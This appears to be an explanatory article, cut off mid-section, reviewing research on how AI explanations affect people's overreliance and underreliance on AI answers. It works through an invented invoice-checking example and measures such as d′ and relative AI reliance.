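# Designing AI explanations that support critical engagement instead of uncritical acceptance

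## What explanations are for when the AI may be wrong

Many AI systems, whether they check invoices, read scans or answer questions in a chatbot, give some explanation with their answers, such as a few sentences of justification, a link, a highlighted phrase or a percentage. A person then decides whether to accept the answer, and the explanation is often the only thing on the screen that could help.

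Research on AI explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It became an organised field in 2016, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched a programme on it and the European Union adopted a data protection law that many read as granting a right to explanation. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a critical position paper by nearly fifty researchers, the central objective of DARPA's programme was users' trust. Trust is an awkward objective for a system that makes mistakes, because users who trust it more will tend to accept more of its answers, including wrong ones. A useful explanation has to make users more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Experiments have tested whether explanations do this in practice, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes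 the findings so far as conflicting.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a clerk has 100 invoices to check against a long contract. An AI has already judged whether each one complies. It is right about 85 invoices and wrong about 15, but the clerk does not know which. Reading the contract unaided takes 12 minutes per invoice. Checking one clause that the AI has quoted takes 2 minutes, and checking a page-long rationale takes 7.

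Each verdict is right or wrong, and the clerk accepts or rejects it. The table follows a grid from Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers. The synthesis applies the grid to AI output in general.

| Invented example | Clerk accepts the verdict | Clerk rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (85 invoices) | Right answer kept | Underreliance |
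| AI is wrong (15 invoices) | Overreliance | Mistake caught |

Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Underreliance is rejecting an answer that is right, and its rate is the share of right answers that the person rejects. Appropriate reliance is accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. The hypothetical clerk who accepts everything has an overreliance rate of 100% and an underreliance rate of zero, and makes 85 correct decisions, the same number the AI would have made alone. Accuracy alone would justify the clerk's time only if the clerk and AI together made more correct decisions than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

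All these terms describe what people do, whereas trust is an attitude. How much people rely on an AI may not match how much they trust it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of experiments, describes a study in which radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI as lower in quality but relied on it anyway.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when more accurate evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a bad recommendation without verifying it, as when the hypothetical clerk refuses to pay a sound invoice because the AI flagged it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when the clerk pays an overcharge that the AI didn't flag. Overreliance can also have other causes. For example,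 a clerk who can't see the contract may accept a wrong verdict because they have no better information.

Passi and colleagues point out that the grid assumes somebody knows the correct answer and that an answer is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Both assumptions may fail for a ten-paragraph chatbot reply. The grid also judges reliance in hindsight. Passi and colleagues quote a thought experiment by Fok and Weld, in which a person who is right 60% of the time works with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to that AI when unsure is sensible, but under the grid this counts as overreliance whenever the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by the AI's expected accuracy. The invented AI is right 85% of the time, well below the level at which the clerk could stop checking.

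### What users see

Explanations come in several forms, and products often combine them.

| Kind | What it consists of | What the invented clerk might see |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted input | Marks on the words or image regions that weighed most in the AI's output | The hourly rate on the invoice, shaded yellow |
| Rationale | Text that argues for the answer given | "The invoice complies because its rate is below the contract's ceiling" |
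| Reasoning trace | Text that a model produces before its answer, in full or as a summary | A long passage working through rates and exceptions, or two lines condensing it |
| Source | A link to outside material, or a quotation from it | The clause on hourly rates, quoted with its page number |
| Confidence display | A number, colour or phrase for how likely the answer is to be right | "Complies: 63%" |

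Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, rarely give an answer without a rationale. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, attribute this to a human preference for longer replies, which models pick up when developers train them on people's ratings. A rationale is therefore the type of explanation that chatbot users see by default. Kim and colleagues caution that it describes why the answer is supposed to be correct, which may not be why the model produced it.

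### Plausible and faithful explanations

The usual terms for this gap come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose developers add a separate text generator to a classifier and train it on explanations written by humans. The generator will write convincing prose about the classifier's decisions, but nothing in its training makes that prose match what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

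More important for the clerk, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing whether or not the model was correct. If a rationale reads equally well for right and wrong verdicts, it cannot help anyone tell them apart. It can only raise acceptance in both rows of the grid.

LLM rationales are prone to this because of how the models are trained. Developers train them on trillions of words and word fragments of human writing and reward human-like output, so their explanations are plausible by default, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024). Reasoning traces can mislead readers because they look more trustworthy, appearing before the answer and resembling a record of how the model reached it. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others in which such traces often failed to capture the actual reasoning. Asking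 readers whether a trace makes sense measures only its plausibility, while testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model. One benchmark described in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) requires the model to make its prediction from an extracted passage alone, which shows whether that passage was enough to support the decision.

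Afroogh and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation of a large neural network would overwhelm most readers, while one simple enough to follow leaves out or distorts what the network does. Their argument applies to explanations added afterwards to opaque models, not to models simple enough to read directly. How much this trade-off matters depends on what the user wants the explanation for.

### Checking an answer and learning about a system

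A user may want to know whether a particular answer is right. They may also want to know how the system behaves in general, including what it does well, what causes it to make mistakes, and when to be suspicious of it. Passi and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations that help people assess whether an output is correct from traditional explanations of why the AI produced it.

An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the model's reasoning to help someone check a single answer. Suppose the AI says an invoice complies with a contract and quotes a clause capping the hourly rate at $120, but the invoice charges $140. The clerk can reject the verdict regardless of how the model reached it, as long as the clause is in the contract and applies to the invoice.

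Explanations have to meet a higher standard when people use them to learn about a system. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical model that doctors could inspect as a whole. The doctors saw that it treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, and suspected that it had learned a spurious correlation. They could catch this because the display showed what the model actually used. An unfaithful explanation would have given them a false belief about the model, which they would have applied to every later case.

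Afroogh and colleagues similarly separate the practical need to verify an AI's recommendations from the scientific goal of understanding its internals. They compare AI to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed for decades based on clinical testing, although its mechanism is still not fully understood. The comparison fits the decision to approve a system better than it fits the clerk's work of checking invoices. Testing could establish that the hypothetical AI is right on 85 invoices in 100, but the clerk would still have to find the other 15.

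### How the problem came to light

By 2020 several experiments had reported that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in each of these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than either people alone or people working with the AI. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0% and people with the AI 74.6%. When the gap is that wide, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score, so a persuasive explanation produces the same result as an informative one.

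Bansal and colleagues therefore tested people with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants labelled beer reviews or Amazon book reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers picked items so that the AI scored 84% on each set of reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, unaided people scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The study recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 completed each condition. Each participant judged 50 reviews or 20 LSAT questions, learned after each one whether they had been right, and earned a bonus for accuracy. On the reviews, the extra bonus required accuracy above 90%, so participants could not earn it by always copying the AI.

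Some participants worked alone, others saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or sentences, chosen by software or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument for the AI's answer. The arguments for correct options came from a prep book, and a researcher wrote the arguments for wrong options in the same tone and at the same length, so that participants would see a similar-sounding explanation when the AI was wrong.

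On all three datasets, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were more accurate than either the AI or people alone. On beer reviews, they scored 89%, against 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's choice gave 88%, a difference well within chance, and did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other two datasets either. The explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT they lowered it when the AI was wrong.

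The book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's choice raised accuracy by 5% on the items it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's errors on this set, so participants learned to discount it. Of the participants whose comments the team analysed, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT. This interpretation was made after the fact, but it fits the idea that explanations do most harm when users can't easily see the mistake.

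Participants' opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to whether it made them more accurate. On beer reviews, 70% of those shown one version of the researcher-chosen highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those shown only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate.

The experiment was limited to crowd workers doing short text tasks with a kind of classifier that predates today's chatbots, but later work has found the same pattern with LLMs. Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions and found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) is closer to the example of the invented clerk. Its participants checked values that an AI had filled in from documents. Those who saw an LLM's explanation decided quickly but relied on the AI too much, which made them less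 accurate.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 journal articles from 2015 to 2025, 11 of them in healthcare, with a total of 19,774 participants. The most common measure of automation bias was agreement with incorrect AI recommendations. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often insufficient to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one study, heatmaps on mammograms helped radiologists only when the AI was right, and promoted over-diagnosis when it was wrong. Complex explanations added mental load, while those with very little detail misled people most. Expertise gave partial protection. In another mammogram study, wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of highly experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

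The evidence in the review is mixed. One study found that explanations can reduce overreliance under certain conditions, and three others found that people mainly accept advice that matches what they already believe. The review also excluded conference papers, where Bansal and colleagues and much of the field publish. Romeo and Conti acknowledge that their search terms missed relevant studies.

The advice to get users to verify AI output rests on fewer experiments than the negative finding about explanations. In one of these experiments, 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard, and those who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly decided more accurately. Warning participants that the system could err made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

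## Measuring whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones

An evaluator has to decide what to count before building two versions of the clerk's screen and comparing them. The counts come from the grid of four outcomes, so the evaluator needs test invoices whose correct verdicts are already known.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers |
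| Underreliance rate | right answers rejected ÷ all right answers |
| False trust | wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted |
| Judgement accuracy | (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers |
| Discrimination (d′) | z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted) |

A person who rejects all AI advice has an overreliance rate of zero but also rejects the advice that is correct, so the overreliance rate means little without the underreliance rate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 13 used an overreliance measure and only 8 used an underreliance measure.

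False trust is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, so it matters most to whoever receives the clerk's work. However, it depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If a clerk accepts 94% of right verdicts and 80% of wrong ones, false trust is 13% when the AI is right 85% of the time and about 4% when it is right 95% of the time, even though the clerk behaves the same way in both cases.

Judgement accuracy is the share of AI answers that the person correctly accepted or rejected. For a yes-or-no verdict, this equals the accuracy of the final decision, because rejecting a wrong "complies" leaves only "does not comply". If the AI chooses among many possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong one still has to find the right one, so final accuracy can be lower than judgement accuracy.

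### Discrimination and readiness to accept

The first four measures all mix the clerk's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones with the clerk's general readiness to accept verdicts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates the two.

Suppose a clerk forms an impression of how right each AI verdict looks and accepts the verdict if that impression is strong enough. Right verdicts look better on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong verdicts look better than some right ones. In its simplest form, signal detection theory assumes that impressions of right and wrong verdicts follow two bell curves with the same spread. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The clerk's threshold for accepting a verdict is a separate quantity.

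The evaluator can infer impressions from acceptance rates, though not observe them directly. The function z converts an acceptance rate into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 98% becomes about 2, and 16% becomes about −1. A clerk who accepts 84% of right verdicts and 50% of wrong ones therefore has a d′ of about 1. So does a clerk who accepts 98% of right verdicts and 84% of wrong ones. The second clerk accepts verdicts more readily but is no better at spotting mistakes. Anyone who accepts right and wrong verdicts equally often has a d′ of zero.

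An explanation can change people's threshold for accepting a verdict or their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. A rationale that is equally plausible for right and wrong verdicts only lowers the threshold, whereas people can use a quoted clause that visibly contradicts a wrong verdict to distinguish it from a right one.

### Three designs for the clerk's screen

Suppose the evaluator tries three designs on the clerk's 100 invoices.

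| Invented example | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Judgement accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 80 of 85 | 12 of 15 | 83% | 80% | 6% | 13% | 0.72 |
| Design B | 78 of 85 | 5 of 15 | 88% | 33% | 8% | 6% | 1.82 |
| Design C | 84 of 85 | 14 of 15 | 85% | 93% | 1% | 14% | 0.76 |

For design A, the acceptance rates are 94% and 80%, which z turns into 1.56 and 0.84, and the difference is 0.72.

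Design B is clearly the best. Ranking A and C is harder, because C has both higher accuracy and higher overreliance. The clerk using C accepts 98 verdicts, compared with 92 under A. These include four more right verdicts and two more wrong ones, so the clerk makes a net two more correct decisions. C's accuracy is still no better than that of accepting everything. The small difference in d′ between A and C is not evidence of better discrimination either, because C's d′ would have been 0.48 if the clerk had accepted one fewer right verdict.

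In the same model, with design A's d′ of 0.72 and an AI that is right 85% of the time, the best threshold gives 85.1% accuracy. Making the clerk more willing to accept the AI's answers could therefore bring them level with the AI but hardly past it. With design B's d′ of 1.82, the best threshold would give about 90%. A clerk who discriminates as poorly as the one using design A has almost no chance of complementary performance, however persuasive or cautious the screen is.

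The formula for d′ fails when somebody accepts all or none of the answers in a group, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total number of answers in each group. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used this correction. The corrected d′ can mislead when the groups differ in size. A clerk who accepts all 100 invoices gets a d′ of 0.66, nearly as high as design A's, but may not have looked at any of them. With equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, the clerk's corrected d′ would be zero, which is the correct value.

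### Comparing answers before and after advice

Design A's count of 80 right verdicts accepted doesn't show how many the clerk would have reached alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, and then let them revise it. They set aside every case in which the first answer already matches the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same, on the grounds that nobody can infer from such a case whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. The remaining cases give two ratios:

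- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose the hypothetical clerk using design A had first judged each invoice alone, agreeing with 70 of the AI's 85 right verdicts and 9 of its 15 wrong ones. After seeing the AI's verdicts, the clerk switched to 10 of the other 15 right ones, for a RAIR of 67%, and rejected 3 of the other 6 wrong ones, for an RSR of 50%. The clerk still accepted 80 right verdicts and 12 wrong ones in total, but only three of those twelve mistakes resulted from seeing the AI's verdicts. The clerk would have made the other nine anyway. Schemmer and colleagues consider the difference between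 these two kinds of mistake important ethically as well as for design.

The method's weakness is that neither ratio includes those nine shared mistakes. A screen that helped the clerk notice an error they and the AI had both made would get no credit. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that such cases matter for complementary performance, but class them as collaboration rather than reliance. The method also requires people to work out their own answer before seeing the AI's, and a clerk may never do that if the screen opens with the verdict. Even so, the method has become standard, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure of this kind.

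Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was wrong on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. One group saw only the AI's advice, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it most. Highlighting raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, a borderline significant result, while RSR went from 72% to 69%, a change well within chance. The researchers conclude that highlighting reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the AI more.

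They also interpret the RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but their figures don't support this. Testing it requires comparing how often people switched to right advice and to wrong advice. An RSR of 72% means that people switched to wrong advice 28% of the time. Without highlighting, they switched to right advice 30% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI advised. With highlighting, they switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, so they distinguished between the two, but only slightly.

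People often stick to their first answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including some by dermatologists and other medical experts. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Using a signal detection model, Berger and colleagues concluded that people are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also follow advice too seldom overall.

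Their remedy removes the need to judge advice. One person and the AI decide independently, and a second person who has seen neither answer breaks any tie. In all 10 datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, the second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, and agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often than people receiving advice did. Accuracy still improved because the AI was right 77% of the time.

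### What each kind of error costs

Under design A, the clerk and the AI together are right less often than the AI alone, which suggests that the clerk should have relied on the AI more. But 12 of the clerk's 17 errors come from accepting wrong verdicts, which suggests that the clerk relied on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contradiction in published experiments and attributes it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which doesn't separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it when they should.

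Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that they follow the AI when it disagrees with their own judgement. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information, and with a restricted version of that ideal who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person does. Reliance loss is the difference in performance between the ideal and the restricted ideal, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the difference between the restricted ideal and the person, and it comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

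They measure both losses in payoffs, the value of the decisions, so errors that barely lower the payoff add little to either loss. For example, if the person and the AI are equally likely to be right about a case, it hardly matters whether the person follows the AI or their own judgment.

Whether design A or C ranks higher also depends on the payoffs. Suppose the hypothetical clerk loses one unit by rejecting a right verdict, for the time wasted on reading the contract. If accepting a wrong verdict also loses one unit, the total loss is 17 for A, 12 for B and 15 for C. If it loses ten units, because the company pays an overcharge and has to recover it, the totals are 125, 57 and 141. C is better than A when accepting a wrong verdict causes less than twice the loss of rejecting a right one, and worse when it causes more than twice. An evaluator should therefore agree on this ratio with the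 people who bear the losses before seeing any results.

When missed errors are expensive, making the clerk warier can cut costs without helping them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose a stern warning has this effect on the clerk using design A. To reduce overreliance to design B's 33%, the clerk would have to become so strict that they accepted only 52 of the 85 right verdicts. False trust would fall from 13% to 9%, but accuracy would drop to 62% and d′ would not change. At ten units per missed error, the warning would cut the total cost from 125 to 83. Rejecting every verdict and reading every contract would cost 85, so the company would save almost nothing by having the AI.

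Lower overreliance doesn't by itself show that a design works, because people may just be rejecting more answers, including right ones. Evaluators need to see d′, or at least separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

### Scepticism, checking and reliance

Asking people whether they trust or like a system is easier than establishing which of its answers were right, but these ratings can miss important changes in how people use the system. In the hotel review experiment, highlighting changed how people used correct advice, yet average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without it. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may put high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

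How often people agree with an AI is also a poor measure of whether they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, unless researchers count the two separately. Campagner and colleagues (2026) analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies and found that up to 81% matched the AI's advice, though that reliance varied in how appropriate it was.

Satisfaction can even rise as decisions get worse. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite an experiment by Spatharioti and others in which people shopping for cars found an LLM search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when their decisions were less accurate. Final accuracy is better evidence than any rating, but it doesn't show how a person arrived at the decision. Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that studies often merge:

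- Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking.
- Checking, which they call verification, is comparing the answer with another source. People may attempt it and still miss the error.
- Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision.

Any one of these can occur without the others. The hypothetical clerk may suspect a verdict is wrong but accept it because the office closes in ten minutes, or may open the contract, read the wrong clause and accept the verdict. A clerk who distrusts computers may reject a wrong verdict without finding the error. If one clerk never suspects a mistake and another looks for it but misses it, an overreliance rate counts both the same way, though the first needs a reason to look and the second needs better evidence.

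Researchers seldom collect enough data to tell these cases apart. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine scepticism. In one study they describe, the interventions made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. If the researchers had measured only scepticism, the interventions would have looked successful.

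Researchers can ask people whether they check answers or observe whether they do, and the two methods have given different results. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) reports that 67% of 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Reported checking had no detectable correlation with trust in chatbots (r = 0.01) and only a weak one with satisfaction. But participants rated their own habits, with one question for trust and one for checking.

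Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, instead recorded which web pages 199 people visited while answering six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Prior trust in chatbots did help explain who checked. Some people checked regardless of the question and others never did. People still relied on the chatbot too much or too little, although everyone could look things up. The logs are better evidence of behaviour, but participants earned a flat £0.10 per question, which gave them little reason to make an effort.

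More checking didn't reliably lead to more correct answers either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. An evaluator would therefore want to record both whether the clerk opened the contract and whether they found the clause that settled the question. Scepticism can't be observed this way, so the evaluator has to ask about it, for example by having the clerk estimate, before deciding, how likely each verdict is to be wrong.

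All these counts are harder to make when the AI writes a long reply. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people may use one part of a reply and reject another, or accept an argument but not its conclusion, and that influence can build up over several turns of conversation. The paper suggests measuring which parts of a reply people accept and how much of its text they keep in their own work. For persuasive replies, it proposes controlled studies with planted errors, which compare how often people rely on claims with how often those claims are correct. If the invented AI wrote a page about each contract, the evaluator could plant errors in some of its claims and compute d′ from the claims that the clerk accepted. For advice with no correct answer, such as career guidance, the paper suggests judging reliance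 by whether the person achieved their goal, which may take weeks to become clear.

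## Making an answer cheaper to check than to work out

A hypothetical clerk can read a contract in 12 minutes, accept an AI's verdict on it in a few seconds, or check the verdict. Checking takes 2 minutes if the AI quotes a clause and 7 if it gives a page-long rationale. If finding out whether the AI is right takes nearly as much time and effort as working out the answer, the AI saves the clerk much time only when the clerk doesn't check.

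### Effort and reward

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose between working out the answer, checking the AI's suggestion and accepting it unchecked. People weigh the effort each option takes against the reward for being right, mostly without noticing. This draws on the idea in behavioural economics that people put in mental effort when the reward justifies it. On this view, designers can reduce overreliance by changing how much effort each option takes, because overreliance isn't a fixed flaw in human thinking.

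An explanation affects the choice only if it makes checking easier relative to the other options. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't do this. One of the tasks Bansal and colleagues used, deciding whether a review is positive, is so easy that an explanation can hardly save any work. The LSAT questions in the same experiment were hard, but reading an argument for an answer took about as much effort as answering the question.

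If the account is right, explanations should reduce overreliance more when they are easy to follow and when the task is harder, since they then save more work. Higher pay for correct answers should also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 crowd workers.

### Five maze studies

Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to find the one that could be reached from the start. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit, with its accuracy fixed at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback, first alone and then with the AI, but got none during the test. Someone guessing at random would match a wrong suggestion only 25% of the time, so frequent agreement with wrong suggestions was a fairly clear sign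 of overreliance.

In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while the other half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. On hard mazes, those who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The estimated reduction was 1.74, with a 95% credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true value) of 0.89 to 2.76. The estimate was 0.92 on medium mazes (interval −0.31 to 2.08) and 0.16 on easy mazes (interval −1.68 to 2.17). These estimates are in the statistical model's own units, not percentage points, so they don't show how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

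The study therefore found a benefit on hard mazes and no clear benefit on easy or medium ones. A caption in an earlier workshop paper, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), also claims a reduction on medium mazes, but that paper's estimates are the same as the study's and neither support the claim nor rule it out. Different people solved the hard mazes, and the researchers analysed those results separately, so the study didn't directly test whether the benefit was larger on hard mazes than on medium ones.

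In the second study, another 170 people received the AI's path as written directions ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. The directions described a complete path, as the highlighting did, but participants had to trace it themselves. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with highlighting on medium and hard mazes. In an exploratory analysis, written directions were no better than giving no explanation at any maze size.

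The third study made the AI's mistakes more obvious. On hard mazes, 16 people saw a highlighted path that stopped if it hit a wall, and 15 saw one that turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong suggestion. This 0% is the only overreliance rate Vasconcelos and colleagues state as a percentage, and it comes from a very small group they recruited after the others. The path that stopped at the wall reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but the study found no clear difference between its effect and that of ordinary highlighting.

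In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other. The higher bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93 in the statistical model's units. Highlighting the path reduced it more, by 2.47.

The fifth study measured how much explanations were worth to 76 people. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits, starting at 50, for solving it with an explanation as well. The lower offer rose when they turned down the explanation and fell when they took it. After five choices, the gap between that offer and 100 credits showed how much pay they would give up for the explanation. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits (about two cents) for highlighting than for written directions. They gave up about 17 more for highlighting on medium mazes than on easy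 ones. People were evidently willing to give up pay to save effort, as the account predicts, but this doesn't show that they used the explanations to catch errors.

### Errors the user can see

All these results depend on the AI's path going through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The researchers arranged this so that poor explanations wouldn't confuse the results. A participant who followed the highlighted path to a wall knew that something was wrong without having to solve the maze, and when the AI was right, its path crossed no walls.

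An explanation is diagnostic if it looks different to the user when the answer is wrong than when it is right. The highlighted paths were diagnostic because the wrong ones went through walls. The LSAT arguments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were much less diagnostic because the wrong ones sounded like the right ones. Users also have to notice the difference. Wrong written directions also went through walls, but finding the crossing took so much work that the directions didn't help.

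The blue path is a limited model for real products. To change the colour at the right point, software has to detect that the AI's path has crossed a wall, and software that can detect this could simply reject the answer. Similarly, if a program can reliably compare a $140 charge with a $120 cap, the invented company shouldn't leave that comparison to the clerk. Diagnostic explanations are most useful for mistakes that a person can recognise and software can't.

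Few real explanations make mistakes as visible as the maze paths did. Vasconcelos acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few ways of producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do. Her team had also run two earlier studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The researchers stopped these early because the effect appeared small, and they did not report the figures. They think the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy to skim. That is plausible, since many participants described skimming or searching for key words, but the maze studies are still the main support for the account.

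### Fok and Weld's argument

Generalising from cases like the maze, Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer quickly. They compare such explanations to solutions of certain mathematical problems, which are slow to find but quick to check. For example, it may take a very long search to find out whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone given a colouring can check it one link at a time.

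In principle, quick verification makes even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right and solves the remaining cases alone, they will be right 82% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80).

To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of them, including the maze studies. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had the same effect.

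The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the outcomes were known. The classification also isn't always obvious. For example, they count written arguments about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment and interactive arguments about long-form questions as verifiable in another. A stronger test would have someone else classify the explanations without seeing the results.

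Whether people can verify an answer depends on the task as well as the form of the explanation. Suppose an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia. Reading that sentence is enough to verify the answer. Now suppose the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The reviewer did praise the effects but concluded that the film was terrible, so the reader has to read the whole review anyway. Fok and Weld describe such explanations as "plausible but wrong".

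An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer. If it says a maze can be solved but draws a path through a wall, the maze may still have a valid path. A user who rejects the answer because of the bad path may be making a mistake, but checking the answer means solving the maze from scratch.

Some answers also can't be verified without evidence about the alternatives. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest path, showing the path to one exit doesn't help much. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to all three would be enough, though users would still have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit.

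### Tasks without a quick check

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on a task where no single obvious feature would show that an answer was wrong. In the study, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and 97 of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had counted most for and against its suggestion. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI. Among the biographies that the AI got wrong, about 92% of people chose the same profession for the clearest and about 47% for the least clear.

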